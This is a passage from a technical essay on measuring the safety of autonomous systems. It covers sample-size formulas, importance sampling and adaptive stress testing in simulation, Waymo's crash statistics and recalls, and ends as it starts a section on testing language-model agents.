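Wiesbrock extends this to a whole operational design domain. The tester first lists the things that can occur in the domain and their properties, such as types of track, signals and weather for an automatic train. These divide the domain into classes of situation. Assigning a probability to every class by hand would be impractical, so the tester gives only the frequency of each property and a simple description of how properties depend on one another, such as that there may be fewer pedestrians on rainy days. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination, and the tester draws test cases from the resulting distribution.

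Random cases of this kind allow a rule for when to stop. The delivery robot needed 2,995 trips without a collision to support a limit of one collision in 1,000 trips. But a robot that collides once in 2,000 trips, and so is twice as good as required, would have only a 22% chance of passing that test. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula that controls both kinds of mistake:

n ≥ (z_α √(p(1 − p)) + z_β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)².

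Here p₀ is the failure limit and p is the failure rate the developer expects. The values z_α and z_β come from the normal distribution and reflect the accepted risks of rejecting a good system and passing a bad one. If both risks are 5%, each z is 1.645, and the robot needs about 31,500 trips.

Testers can also use the model to target groups whose failure rates an average would hide. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector is allowed to miss a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the limit, although the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. The remedy is to apply the limit to each group separately and draw each group's test cases from the situations its members are likely to be in.

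Combinatorial testing uses covering arrays, which deliberately include rare combinations that a representative sample would mostly miss. Wiesbrock criticises the method because its results are not representative, but testers can use both covering arrays and representative samples. Wiesbrock also shows how to reweight existing results to match the modelled frequencies, provided that the tests include every class that matters.

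The method depends on an accurate model. Ideally, the tester would divide the classes until the network was equally likely to fail on every case in a class, but Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible in practice. The model can also be wrong about dependencies. Lightning and storms can occur separately but often occur together, so a model that treats them as independent will greatly underestimate how often they coincide.

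### From a detector's score to a vehicle's safety

The experiments on images and sensors score a component on recorded data, mostly one moment at a time, but a vehicle's safety depends on what happens over a series of moments. Suppose two detectors have the same score per frame, each missing a pedestrian in one frame out of ten. A car that takes ten frames a second must detect her within half a second to stop in time. If the first detector's misses are independent, the chance that it misses her in five frames in a row is one in 100,000. If the second detector's misses all come from a smear on the lens that hides her throughout, the chance could be nearly one in ten.

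The risk also depends on the software that uses the detections, which may keep tracking a pedestrian the detector has briefly lost or brake for an object that was never there. Mean average precision does not distinguish between missing a car parked on the far side of the road and missing one stopped directly ahead.

These experiments also do not measure how often the conditions they simulate occur. Kumar and colleagues simulated obscured lenses and weak lidar returns because the recorded drives contained too few severe cases to study. Their scores show how much an obscured camera affects one network's performance. How often a camera is obscured in service depends on the climate, the vehicle's design and how often someone cleans the lens.

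## Searching for rare failures in simulation

To find out what a missed detection leads to, testers have to run the whole system in a closed-loop test, where the system's actions change the inputs it receives next. If the car brakes, it approaches the pedestrian more slowly, its cameras have more time to detect her, and she may decide to hurry across.

Replaying a recorded drive takes less work than simulating one, but the recorded scene does not change in response to the robot's actions. Suppose the delivery robot once waited two seconds at a kerb while a pedestrian walked round it, and its makers replay the recording to a new version of the software that does not wait. At 1.5 metres a second, the new version should be three metres further on after those two seconds, but the images still show the view from the kerb. From then on, the software bases every decision on inputs the robot would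 never have received. The recorded pedestrian also keeps walking round the robot's old position. If her path crosses the new one, the tester will count a collision that a real person would have avoided by stopping.

Testers can still use a recording to score a detector frame by frame, since the detections do not move the camera. They can also use it to test a new version of the planning software fairly until that version first acts differently from what was recorded. This is likely to happen sooner the more a system decides for itself. To test beyond that point, they need a track or a simulator, usually a simulator for dangerous situations.

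### The cost of random simulation

The simplest method is to draw scenarios at random from the operational profile and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, then n runs produce np failures on average, with a standard deviation of about √(np) when p is small. The relative error of the estimated failure rate is therefore about

√(np) / np = 1/√(np).

Estimating a failure probability with an error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures, so a one-in-a-million probability takes about 100 million runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. As with the zero-failure bound, the number of input channels does not appear in the formula.

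*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,000 random simulation runs of a commercial driverless lorry's software, which took about 26 hours on a cloud computer that costs $1.20 an hour. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one such computer 150 years and cost about $1.6 million. A large company could spread the work over many machines, but it would have to pay again for each type of manoeuvre and perhaps for each software update.

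### Steering scenarios towards failure

None of those 2,000 runs ended in a collision. In each run, another vehicle cut in front of the lorry on a highway while random errors distorted the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. By the zero-failure bound, this shows only that the collision rate under these conditions is probably below 0.15%.

Adaptive search uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. In adaptive stress testing, one of two methods that Warner and colleagues tried, a learning program chooses the position errors at each moment of a run. It receives a penalty if the lorry misses the other vehicle, and a wider miss brings a larger penalty. It also receives a penalty for improbable errors. After 1,000 training runs, the program made the lorry collide in 94.6% of 300 further runs.

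The other method trains a generative model on the 30% of runs that came closest to a collision, draws new runs from it, and repeats the process. It produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the errors involved were more varied and much more probable.

The percentages in both results measure how well the search worked, not how often the lorry would crash in use. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes falsification, which looks for individual failures, from estimating a failure probability. The two are easy to confuse. In *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) trained a simulated pedestrian to get dangerously close to a car, then treated the proportion of safe scenarios as the probability that the car meets its specification. But dangerous scenarios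 become more common as the pedestrian learns, so this figure depends on how long the training lasts. The pedestrian could also move at up to 10 metres a second, roughly the pace of an Olympic sprinter.

The number of failures found can also be higher than the number of faults. Warner and colleagues warn that adaptive stress testing tends to settle on one way of causing a crash, and the failures they analysed fell into three groups. Some failures are not caused by a fault. In four of the nine collisions from the generative model, the lorry could not physically have braked in time, which left five that the planner should have avoided.

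Another kind of search looks for the boundary between success and failure. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) presents a tool that runs more simulations wherever neighbouring scenarios have different outcomes. It returns pairs of similar scenarios on opposite sides of a boundary, which help an engineer find the cause of the difference. In one pair, an underwater vehicle had slightly different time windows for transmitting data. With the shorter window, it turned back earlier and saved enough fuel to finish its mission, but then became trapped and had to cross a forbidden area to get home.

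Extra inputs make such boundaries harder to find. On artificial test functions, the search needed fewer than 1,000 samples with two inputs but more than 10,000 to find 90% of the boundaries with three. The underwater vehicle had 18 inputs, and after about 850,000 simulations the search's samples were on average only about 10% closer to a boundary than evenly spread samples, even though the search gave less weight to inputs that hardly affected the outcome.

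### Reweighting the dangerous cases

Importance sampling lets a tester simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and still estimate the actual failure rate. Suppose somebody steps out in front of the delivery robot on one trip in 1,000, and the robot hits that person one time in ten. The robot then has a collision on one trip in 10,000, and plain simulation would need a million trips to estimate that rate to within 10%.

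The tester instead makes somebody step out on half of the simulated trips. This is 500 times too often, so each resulting collision counts as 1/500 of a collision. Out of 2,000 trips, about 1,000 include a person stepping out and about 100 end in a collision. The estimated rate is

100 × (1/500) ÷ 2,000 = 1/10,000.

The error is again about 10%, because the estimate rests on about 100 collisions, but the tester has run 500 times fewer trips. In general, if a run x has natural probability P(x) and the tester draws it with probability q(x), then

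estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over failed runs of P(x)/q(x).

The ratio P(x)/q(x) is the run's weight. The estimate is right on average as long as the tester gives every possible failure some chance of appearing.

An estimate that is right on average may still be far off in a single experiment. Suppose glare also makes the robot collide on one in 10,000 of the trips on which nobody steps out, so that its true collision rate is two in 10,000. The sample contains only about 1,000 of these trips, each with a weight of about two. Roughly nine times in ten, none of them ends in a collision, and the estimate is half the true rate. In the remaining cases, there is usually one glare collision, which adds ten times as much to the estimate as the 100 other collisions together and makes it more than five times the true rate. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing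 Flows* (2025) likewise attributes highly variable weights and inaccurate estimates to a poor match between the distribution a tester draws from and the one she wants to learn about.

The weights are harder to control when a failure develops over many steps. Suppose a simulated pedestrian naturally swerves with probability 10% at each step, and the tester raises this to 50%. Every swerve multiplies the run's weight by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and every step without one multiplies it by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After ten steps, the weight can range from about one ten-millionth to about 357.

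The average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight is 1.64 for one step and

1.64^T

for T steps. If failures are spread over all kinds of runs, the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to this number. It reaches 141 after ten steps and 55 billion after 50, which take the robot five seconds if it decides ten times a second. With k such pedestrians the exponent becomes kT, as it did in the count of input histories. More inputs and longer unsupervised runs therefore make importance sampling unstable for much the same reason that they make exhaustive testing impossible.

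In theory, a tester could avoid the problem by drawing only runs that fail, in proportion to their natural probabilities. All the weights would then be equal, but the tester would have to know in advance which runs fail. Practical methods approximate this distribution using failures already found. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) fits a mixture of fairly simple distributions, so the weights remain easy to compute even with many variables.

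### Removing the uninformative moments

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reduced the problem for simulated traffic. It built on the team's earlier finding that testers can interfere at only a few moments. Whenever the simulated traffic behaves naturally, P and q are equal, so the weight does not change. If the tester in the swerving pedestrian example interfered at two of the 50 steps, the average squared weight would be 1.64², or about 2.7, instead of 55 billion.

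The hard part is choosing when a car should make a dangerous move. In the simulator, which the researchers based on recorded traffic, each surrounding car takes one of 33 actions every tenth of a second: 31 levels of acceleration or braking and a lane change to either side. A criticality measure gives a cautious estimate of the chance of a crash within about the next second. If it shows no danger, all the cars behave naturally. Otherwise, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a dangerous move.

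The network learns by reinforcement learning. It tries different choices and receives a higher reward when the weighted estimates vary less. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because of the curse of rarity. Dense reinforcement learning deletes the moments that could not have led to a crash and joins the rest. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the test car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes and hit it. The method removes the 28 uneventful steps in between, so the network can connect the first move with the crash.

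Feng and colleagues first compared the two kinds of learning on the simpler task of causing crashes. The dense version discarded 99.3% of the steps and learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary version used all the data and made no progress.

They then estimated the crash rate of a simulated car over 400 metres of two-lane highway. It crashed about 1.6 times in ten million ordinary runs. Estimating that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes, or about 190 million ordinary runs. With the trained traffic, it took an average of 91,000 runs, about 2,100 times fewer. The researchers checked the result against 234 million ordinary runs. The trained traffic caused crashes 20,000 times more often than ordinary traffic, but after weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed with those from the ordinary runs to within the precision of the estimates.

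The speedup was smaller for long trips, about 940 times for 25 kilometres. Without retraining, the same trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving system about 1,000 times faster than ordinary simulation. This is useful to developers who must test each new software version.

In the last experiments, a real car drove round two test tracks while its software received simulated traffic. These experiments needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision as more than 20 million ordinary tests on each, a reduction by a factor of the order of 100,000.

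The group has since applied the idea to training as well as measurement. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 driving paper that used avoidable crashes and near misses to train a specialist driving program, which takes over when the risk is high. He, Tian and colleagues extended this to legged robots and robot arms, and cut failure rates by 8% to 67% depending on the task. Their model's risk scores rank situations but are not failure probabilities, and they warn that multiplying ratios over many steps can still produce large weights.

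Training on rare failures can also lower performance on ordinary cases. In a small classification experiment with a fixed amount of data, He and colleagues compared training on ten critical regions and one ordinary region with training on one critical region and ten ordinary ones. Compared with the second mix, the first raised accuracy on the other nine critical regions from 45.4% to 77.2%, but lowered it on ordinary cases from 92.4% to 70.8%. Developers who repair rare failures this way therefore also need to repeat their ordinary tests.

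### Simulated pedestrians and AI-written scenarios

Importance sampling requires a natural probability for every action. Many testers don't have these probabilities and only want varied, demanding tests. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) compared six kinds of simulated pedestrian on a straight, 99-metre stretch of road. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Each kind appeared in groups of one to five, with 500 tests for each group size. The table gives the percentage of interesting tests.

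| How the pedestrians behave | One pedestrian | Five pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Act at random | 3.8 | 22.8 |
| Start crossing at a random moment | 5.6 | 29.8 |
| Cross when the car is near | 11.2 | 38.6 |
| Choose one of the group to cross when the car is near | 11.2 | 34.0 |
| Plan ahead to get close to the car without moving erratically | 14.1 | 37.0 |
| Learn from rewards | 16.0 | 40.2 |

A single learning pedestrian produced four times as many interesting tests as a random one, but with five pedestrians the ratio was less than two. The learning pedestrian also needed about seven times as much processor time, so it reduces total processor time only if simulating the car takes much more than simulating the pedestrian.

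In small groups, the more purposeful pedestrians covered fewer situations, partly because each test stopped as soon as it became interesting. Random pedestrians covered many situations, but often by moving in ways no real person would. Franco-Vivo did not count how many tests the car passed, so the results show how often pedestrians challenged the car but not how many faults they exposed.

Language models can write whole scenarios. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used two language models running on a laptop to test a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One model proposed layouts based on a description of the robot, its surroundings and its requirements. The other criticised the layouts, and the first revised them. The simulator ran a layout 50 times, and a program then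 checked the results. If the robot had failed often enough, the program prompted for similar layouts. Otherwise, it prompted for something new.

The researchers compared 512 of these layouts with 512 from each of two random generators, running each layout 50 times for a total of 25,600 runs per method. The robot completed about 80% of the runs in the random layouts. In the layouts devised by the language models, it completed a smaller share and hit more obstacles. In one of the worst layouts, which had obstacles packed around the starting point, it collided 89 times in 50 runs.

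Some of the extra failures may have come from crowding the room, because the models usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, whereas the random generators varied both numbers. The result therefore does not show that the models understood the robot's weaknesses. A random generator fixed at the same maximum would have been a fairer comparison. Some of the models' layouts exceeded the limit of ten obstacles, which put them outside the conditions the robot was meant to handle. The models also covered fewer arrangements than the random generators, and Hodge and colleagues recommend using both.

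### What the simulator leaves out

The main objection to all these methods is that they cannot find failures caused by something the simulator lacks. The highway simulator represents moving vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather. The simulated lorry can misjudge another vehicle's position, but it never fails to detect the vehicle. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, add that what a simulator does include may not be realistic.

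Importance sampling does not remove this problem. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because, on average, the estimates match those from ordinary runs in the same simulated traffic. If the simulated drivers are more careful than real ones, both sets of estimates will understate the danger.

A language model's output may include hazards that no engineer had listed, but engineers can test them in simulation only if the simulator can represent them. Hodge and colleagues used simulators that could only arrange obstacles and tiles. To test a carnival float, for example, somebody would first have to build one in the simulator and decide how it moves.

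The objection is much weaker when testers use simulation only to find faults. Engineers can try to reproduce a simulated failure on a test track, and if it happens there, the simulator's omissions do not matter. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which even a crude simulator exposed bugs in a robot's navigation. But many simulated runs without a failure are evidence only about the situations simulated. For the unlisted situations in the earlier formula for total risk, developers still need representative road miles or some other argument.

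Warner and colleagues offer a partial answer for sensor errors. They treat their simulated errors as the largest that the lorry's specification allows, rather than trying to copy a particular sensor. They argue that a lorry whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is reasonable for the kind of error they simulated, which shifts the other vehicle's apparent position by a random amount, but it does not cover a sensor that loses track of the vehicle altogether.

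### Comparing simulated and real results

Mullins tested predictions from simulation on a real underwater vehicle at a US Navy range in 2017. Before the trials, the team measured the vehicle's drag, buoyancy and battery use and added realistic navigation errors to the simulator. They ran 120,000 simulated scenarios and selected five pairs, each made up of two similar scenarios in which the vehicle should behave differently.

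Two pairs matched the simulation closely, although bad weather limited one of them to a single run. In a third pair, the vehicle abandoned a waypoint as predicted but then followed a different route. In each of the other two pairs, both scenarios initially fell on the same side of the boundary. The tidal data bore almost no relation to the actual currents, and the vehicle's speed differed from the simulated speed. After the team adjusted the battery levels or time windows, the predicted differences appeared.

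The simulator therefore identified real changes in behaviour but misplaced some of the boundaries between behaviours. The team expected this because they had rerun the chosen scenarios with small variations and seen which other behaviours resulted. Five pairs on one vehicle are a small sample and do not show how well a simulator predicts failure rates.

Misplacing the boundary between success and failure in a simulator does more harm to an estimate of the failure rate than to a search for faults. Suppose a robot's errors in judging distance follow a normal distribution, and in the simulator it collides only when an error is more than four standard deviations too high. That happens about once in 32,000 trips. If the real robot collides when an error is more than 3.5 standard deviations too high, it does so about once in 4,300 trips. Importance sampling could estimate the simulated rate to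 within 10%, but the estimate would still be about seven times lower than the real rate.

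## What deployed fleets and accidents show

Testing cars in service requires no simulator, because they encounter each kind of situation on real streets as often as it naturally occurs. The largest record comes from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project. Its robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, although they can request advice from remote staff. According to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places.

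| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply three (two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix), compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The count may be slightly low because Waymo needs the police report to classify a crash as serious and cannot always get it in time. Two more such crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

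Waymo counts every crash that involved one of its moving cars, whoever caused it. The benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared to a predicted 169, but a car can do little to stop another from hitting it from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a newsletter article about 78 of the more serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

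### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo's researchers estimate human drivers' crash rates from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's own figures count its vehicles, so comparing them with the lower rate would overstate Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers' by a factor of about 1.7.

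Police never hear about many minor injuries, whereas Waymo must report all of its injury crashes. The researchers therefore raise the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of such crashes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates go unreported. Finally, they give more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

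The correction for unreported injuries is a national average, and the true figure may differ between cities. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo's comparisons for serious injuries and airbag deployments use no such correction.

Airbag crashes fell by the same 82%, and airbags deploy in a Waymo whether or not anyone is inside. This answers another objection, that many robotaxis drive empty, which lowers the number of injuries without making the driving any better.

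The benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating it shows that Waymo's cars crash less than the drivers now on the road, but not that they are as safe as a careful driver. It also includes some old cars without modern safety features. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared 25 million Waymo miles with human driving in recent car models and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo. Nobody has yet adjusted the benchmark for time of day, because the mileage estimates for human drivers are annual averages.

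### The insurance institute's comparison

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) avoids estimating how many crashes people fail to report. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until mid-2025 they had to report even the slightest contact. The researchers collected the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents away from public roads, those with a person driving, those that were not really crashes (such as running over small debris), and two with incomplete descriptions.

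For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles by then, and human drivers 222 billion in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

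These judgements are subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they counted every "maybe" against Waymo. The study's agreement with the company's own figures is reassuring, but it isn't a direct check on them because the study covers a much earlier and smaller part of Waymo's record.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. With so little data, Waymo's true rate could have been anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

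The choice of benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues calculated that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles there, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the busy districts its cars serve. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it depends on a statistical model of how crash risk varies across the city. Even against the institute's lower benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

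Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for other companies because only Waymo published its mileage in enough detail. They identified 50 crashes involving Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, but without detailed mileage they could not judge whether that was a good record. They also warn that reading every report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

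### Why 271 million miles do not settle the death rate

Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to show a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. But their figure assumes no deaths at all, regardless of fault. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports to the end of 2024. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person, according to the online tracker Humanoid Liability. The law firm Reyes Law counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles through August 2026 and says that nobody has proved what caused them.

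Neither is an official count, but even one death violates the condition. Supporting the same claim would take about 435 million miles with one death and about 711 million with three.

The comparison also depends on the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock used deaths per mile on all American roads, which works out to about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. In the institute's data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of city driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver. At that rate, human drivers would have about one fatal crash in the study's 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of having none, and about six in 271.3 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have three or fewer over the longer distance about 15% of the time.

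Waymo does not publish a comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It points instead to causes of fatal crashes that its design should remove, such as drunk driving and speeding, and to simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. These arguments about the design are reasonable grounds for expecting fewer deaths, but they are not based on results from the fleet.

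### New software and new cities

The 271.3 million miles cover many software releases. Waymo defends combining them as common practice in vehicle safety research, and notes that dividing the miles by release would weaken each comparison. Many of the miles are also recent. Judging by Waymo's figures for December 2025, its cars drove about 100 million of them in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week.

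At that pace, less than four weeks of driving without a serious-injury crash would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a new release's rate of such crashes was no higher than the human benchmark. The same test for deaths would take about 16 months even if nobody died, and Waymo would replace the software several times in that time. A claim about deaths therefore has to rely partly on miles driven by older releases.

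Each new city raises a similar problem, because its streets, drivers and weather may differ from those elsewhere. Waymo recorded no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. For a city with no such crashes in m million miles, the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit on the crash rate of about 3/m per million miles. The last column gives the chance that a fleet with the human crash rate would also have recorded none in the same miles.

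| City | Miles driven (millions) | Human benchmark | Upper limit for Waymo | Chance of no crashes at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | under 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 15% |

The evidence from Los Angeles is very strong. In Austin, the upper limit is only just below the benchmark, and only because the limits in the table are one-sided, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the side of underestimating the crash rate. Waymo publishes two-sided intervals, which would raise Austin's limit to about 0.175 and make the comparison inconclusive.

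Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but its cars have not yet driven enough there for that record alone to show an improvement. They would need about 13.6 million miles without such a crash, and they have driven 8.6 million. They had 87% fewer injury crashes of all kinds in Atlanta than the benchmark predicts, so the lack of proof does not suggest that they drive badly there. An assessor could also use results from other cities, but would then have to argue that Atlanta is similar enough to them.

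That argument becomes harder to make as the service spreads. Waymo operated in 15 US cities by November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The published comparison covers five cities, none of which gets much snow, so it contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

### What combined in individual accidents

An accident investigation may show which combination of conditions caused a failure, which a crash rate cannot. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each switch it discarded the record of her earlier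 movement, and it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, whose job was to catch such errors, was looking at a phone.

Darkness, a bicycle, a crossing place the designers had not considered and an inattentive driver are each common enough. A tester could have covered darkness and bicycles and still missed the failure by placing every simulated pedestrian at a crosswalk. Testing the software separately from the driver would also have left out the driver's inattention.

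In the Cruise crash that Teoh and colleagues mention, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim and probably made the injuries worse. A simulated test usually stops at the collision and records a pass or a failure, but part of the harm in this crash came afterwards, when the car's software had to choose what to do next. According to Teoh and colleagues, the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

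### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for such buses and then driving on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains the company's account, traces this to an existing software feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and a new way of predicting what other road users will do, which Waymo introduced in a release dated 20 August. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a stationary Waymo as an obstruction to the school bus and instructed it to move.

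This is an interaction fault between an old feature and a new one near a stopped school bus. The old feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. Waymo evaluates every release before using it, but its tests evidently missed this combination, though the recall report does not list them. The company found the first known case in September by monitoring its fleet. It had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, after 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

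The problem continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), whose findings are preliminary, notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Even a perfect test of the driving software would have missed this failure, because the wrong answer came from a person. Sparrow and colleagues expected such shared decisions to be the hardest to test.

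In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). According to The Machine Record, an online registry, NHTSA said that most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo finished correcting the software. This does not show that the original fault survived, because the Austin incident had a different immediate cause.

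### Floods and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep, slowed and drove in. Nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) limits the defect to faster roads, where the cars might slow for a flood but not stop. The car would have passed a test that scored only detection, and it might also have passed a test on slow streets.

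Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. A month later, SFist (2026) reported that the company had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

Problems on freeways were more persistent. In April 2026, Waymo recorded six cases in Phoenix in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to prevent this. Then, on 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones closing off a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second explanation again involves a combination of conditions,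 because a car that handles a construction zone correctly when no other hazard is present may enter one to avoid something else.

Waymo updated the software and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. California banned the cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

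Waymo's published crash rates could not have revealed this problem, because the human benchmark excludes freeways and the company had too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The school bus fault occurred on ordinary streets, but the crash rates would not have revealed it either, because it caused no collisions. If one illegal pass in 1,000 ended with a car hitting a child, there would have been only about a 1% chance that any of the 12 passes that led to citations caused a crash.

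Fleet data can measure average risk in the conditions the cars have driven in, and Waymo's data are strong evidence of fewer injuries on the city streets it has served longest. But Waymo could collect that evidence only by putting the cars into service. It would have to do the same to measure their crash rate on freeways or in snow, where it would start with almost no miles.

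## Testing language-model agents

Waymo's past driving is good evidence of how its cars will drive in the future, because a city's streets change slowly and nobody alters them to cause crashes. An agent built on a language model works in a less stable environment. A language model is a learned component that generates text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that carries out the requests it writes, such as to open a file or send an email. The program adds each result to the text the model reads before writing its next request. This cycle can run for hours without anyone approving a step.

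Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to keep its supplier records up to date. The agent reads emails, web pages and spreadsheets, keeps notes for itself, and can change the bank details the company uses to pay each supplier. In the growth formula, v^(kT), the number of channels k is modest, and T is the number of steps the agent takes by itself. Testing is difficult because of v, the number of values each channel can take. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an email of 100 tokens could take 10^500 forms.

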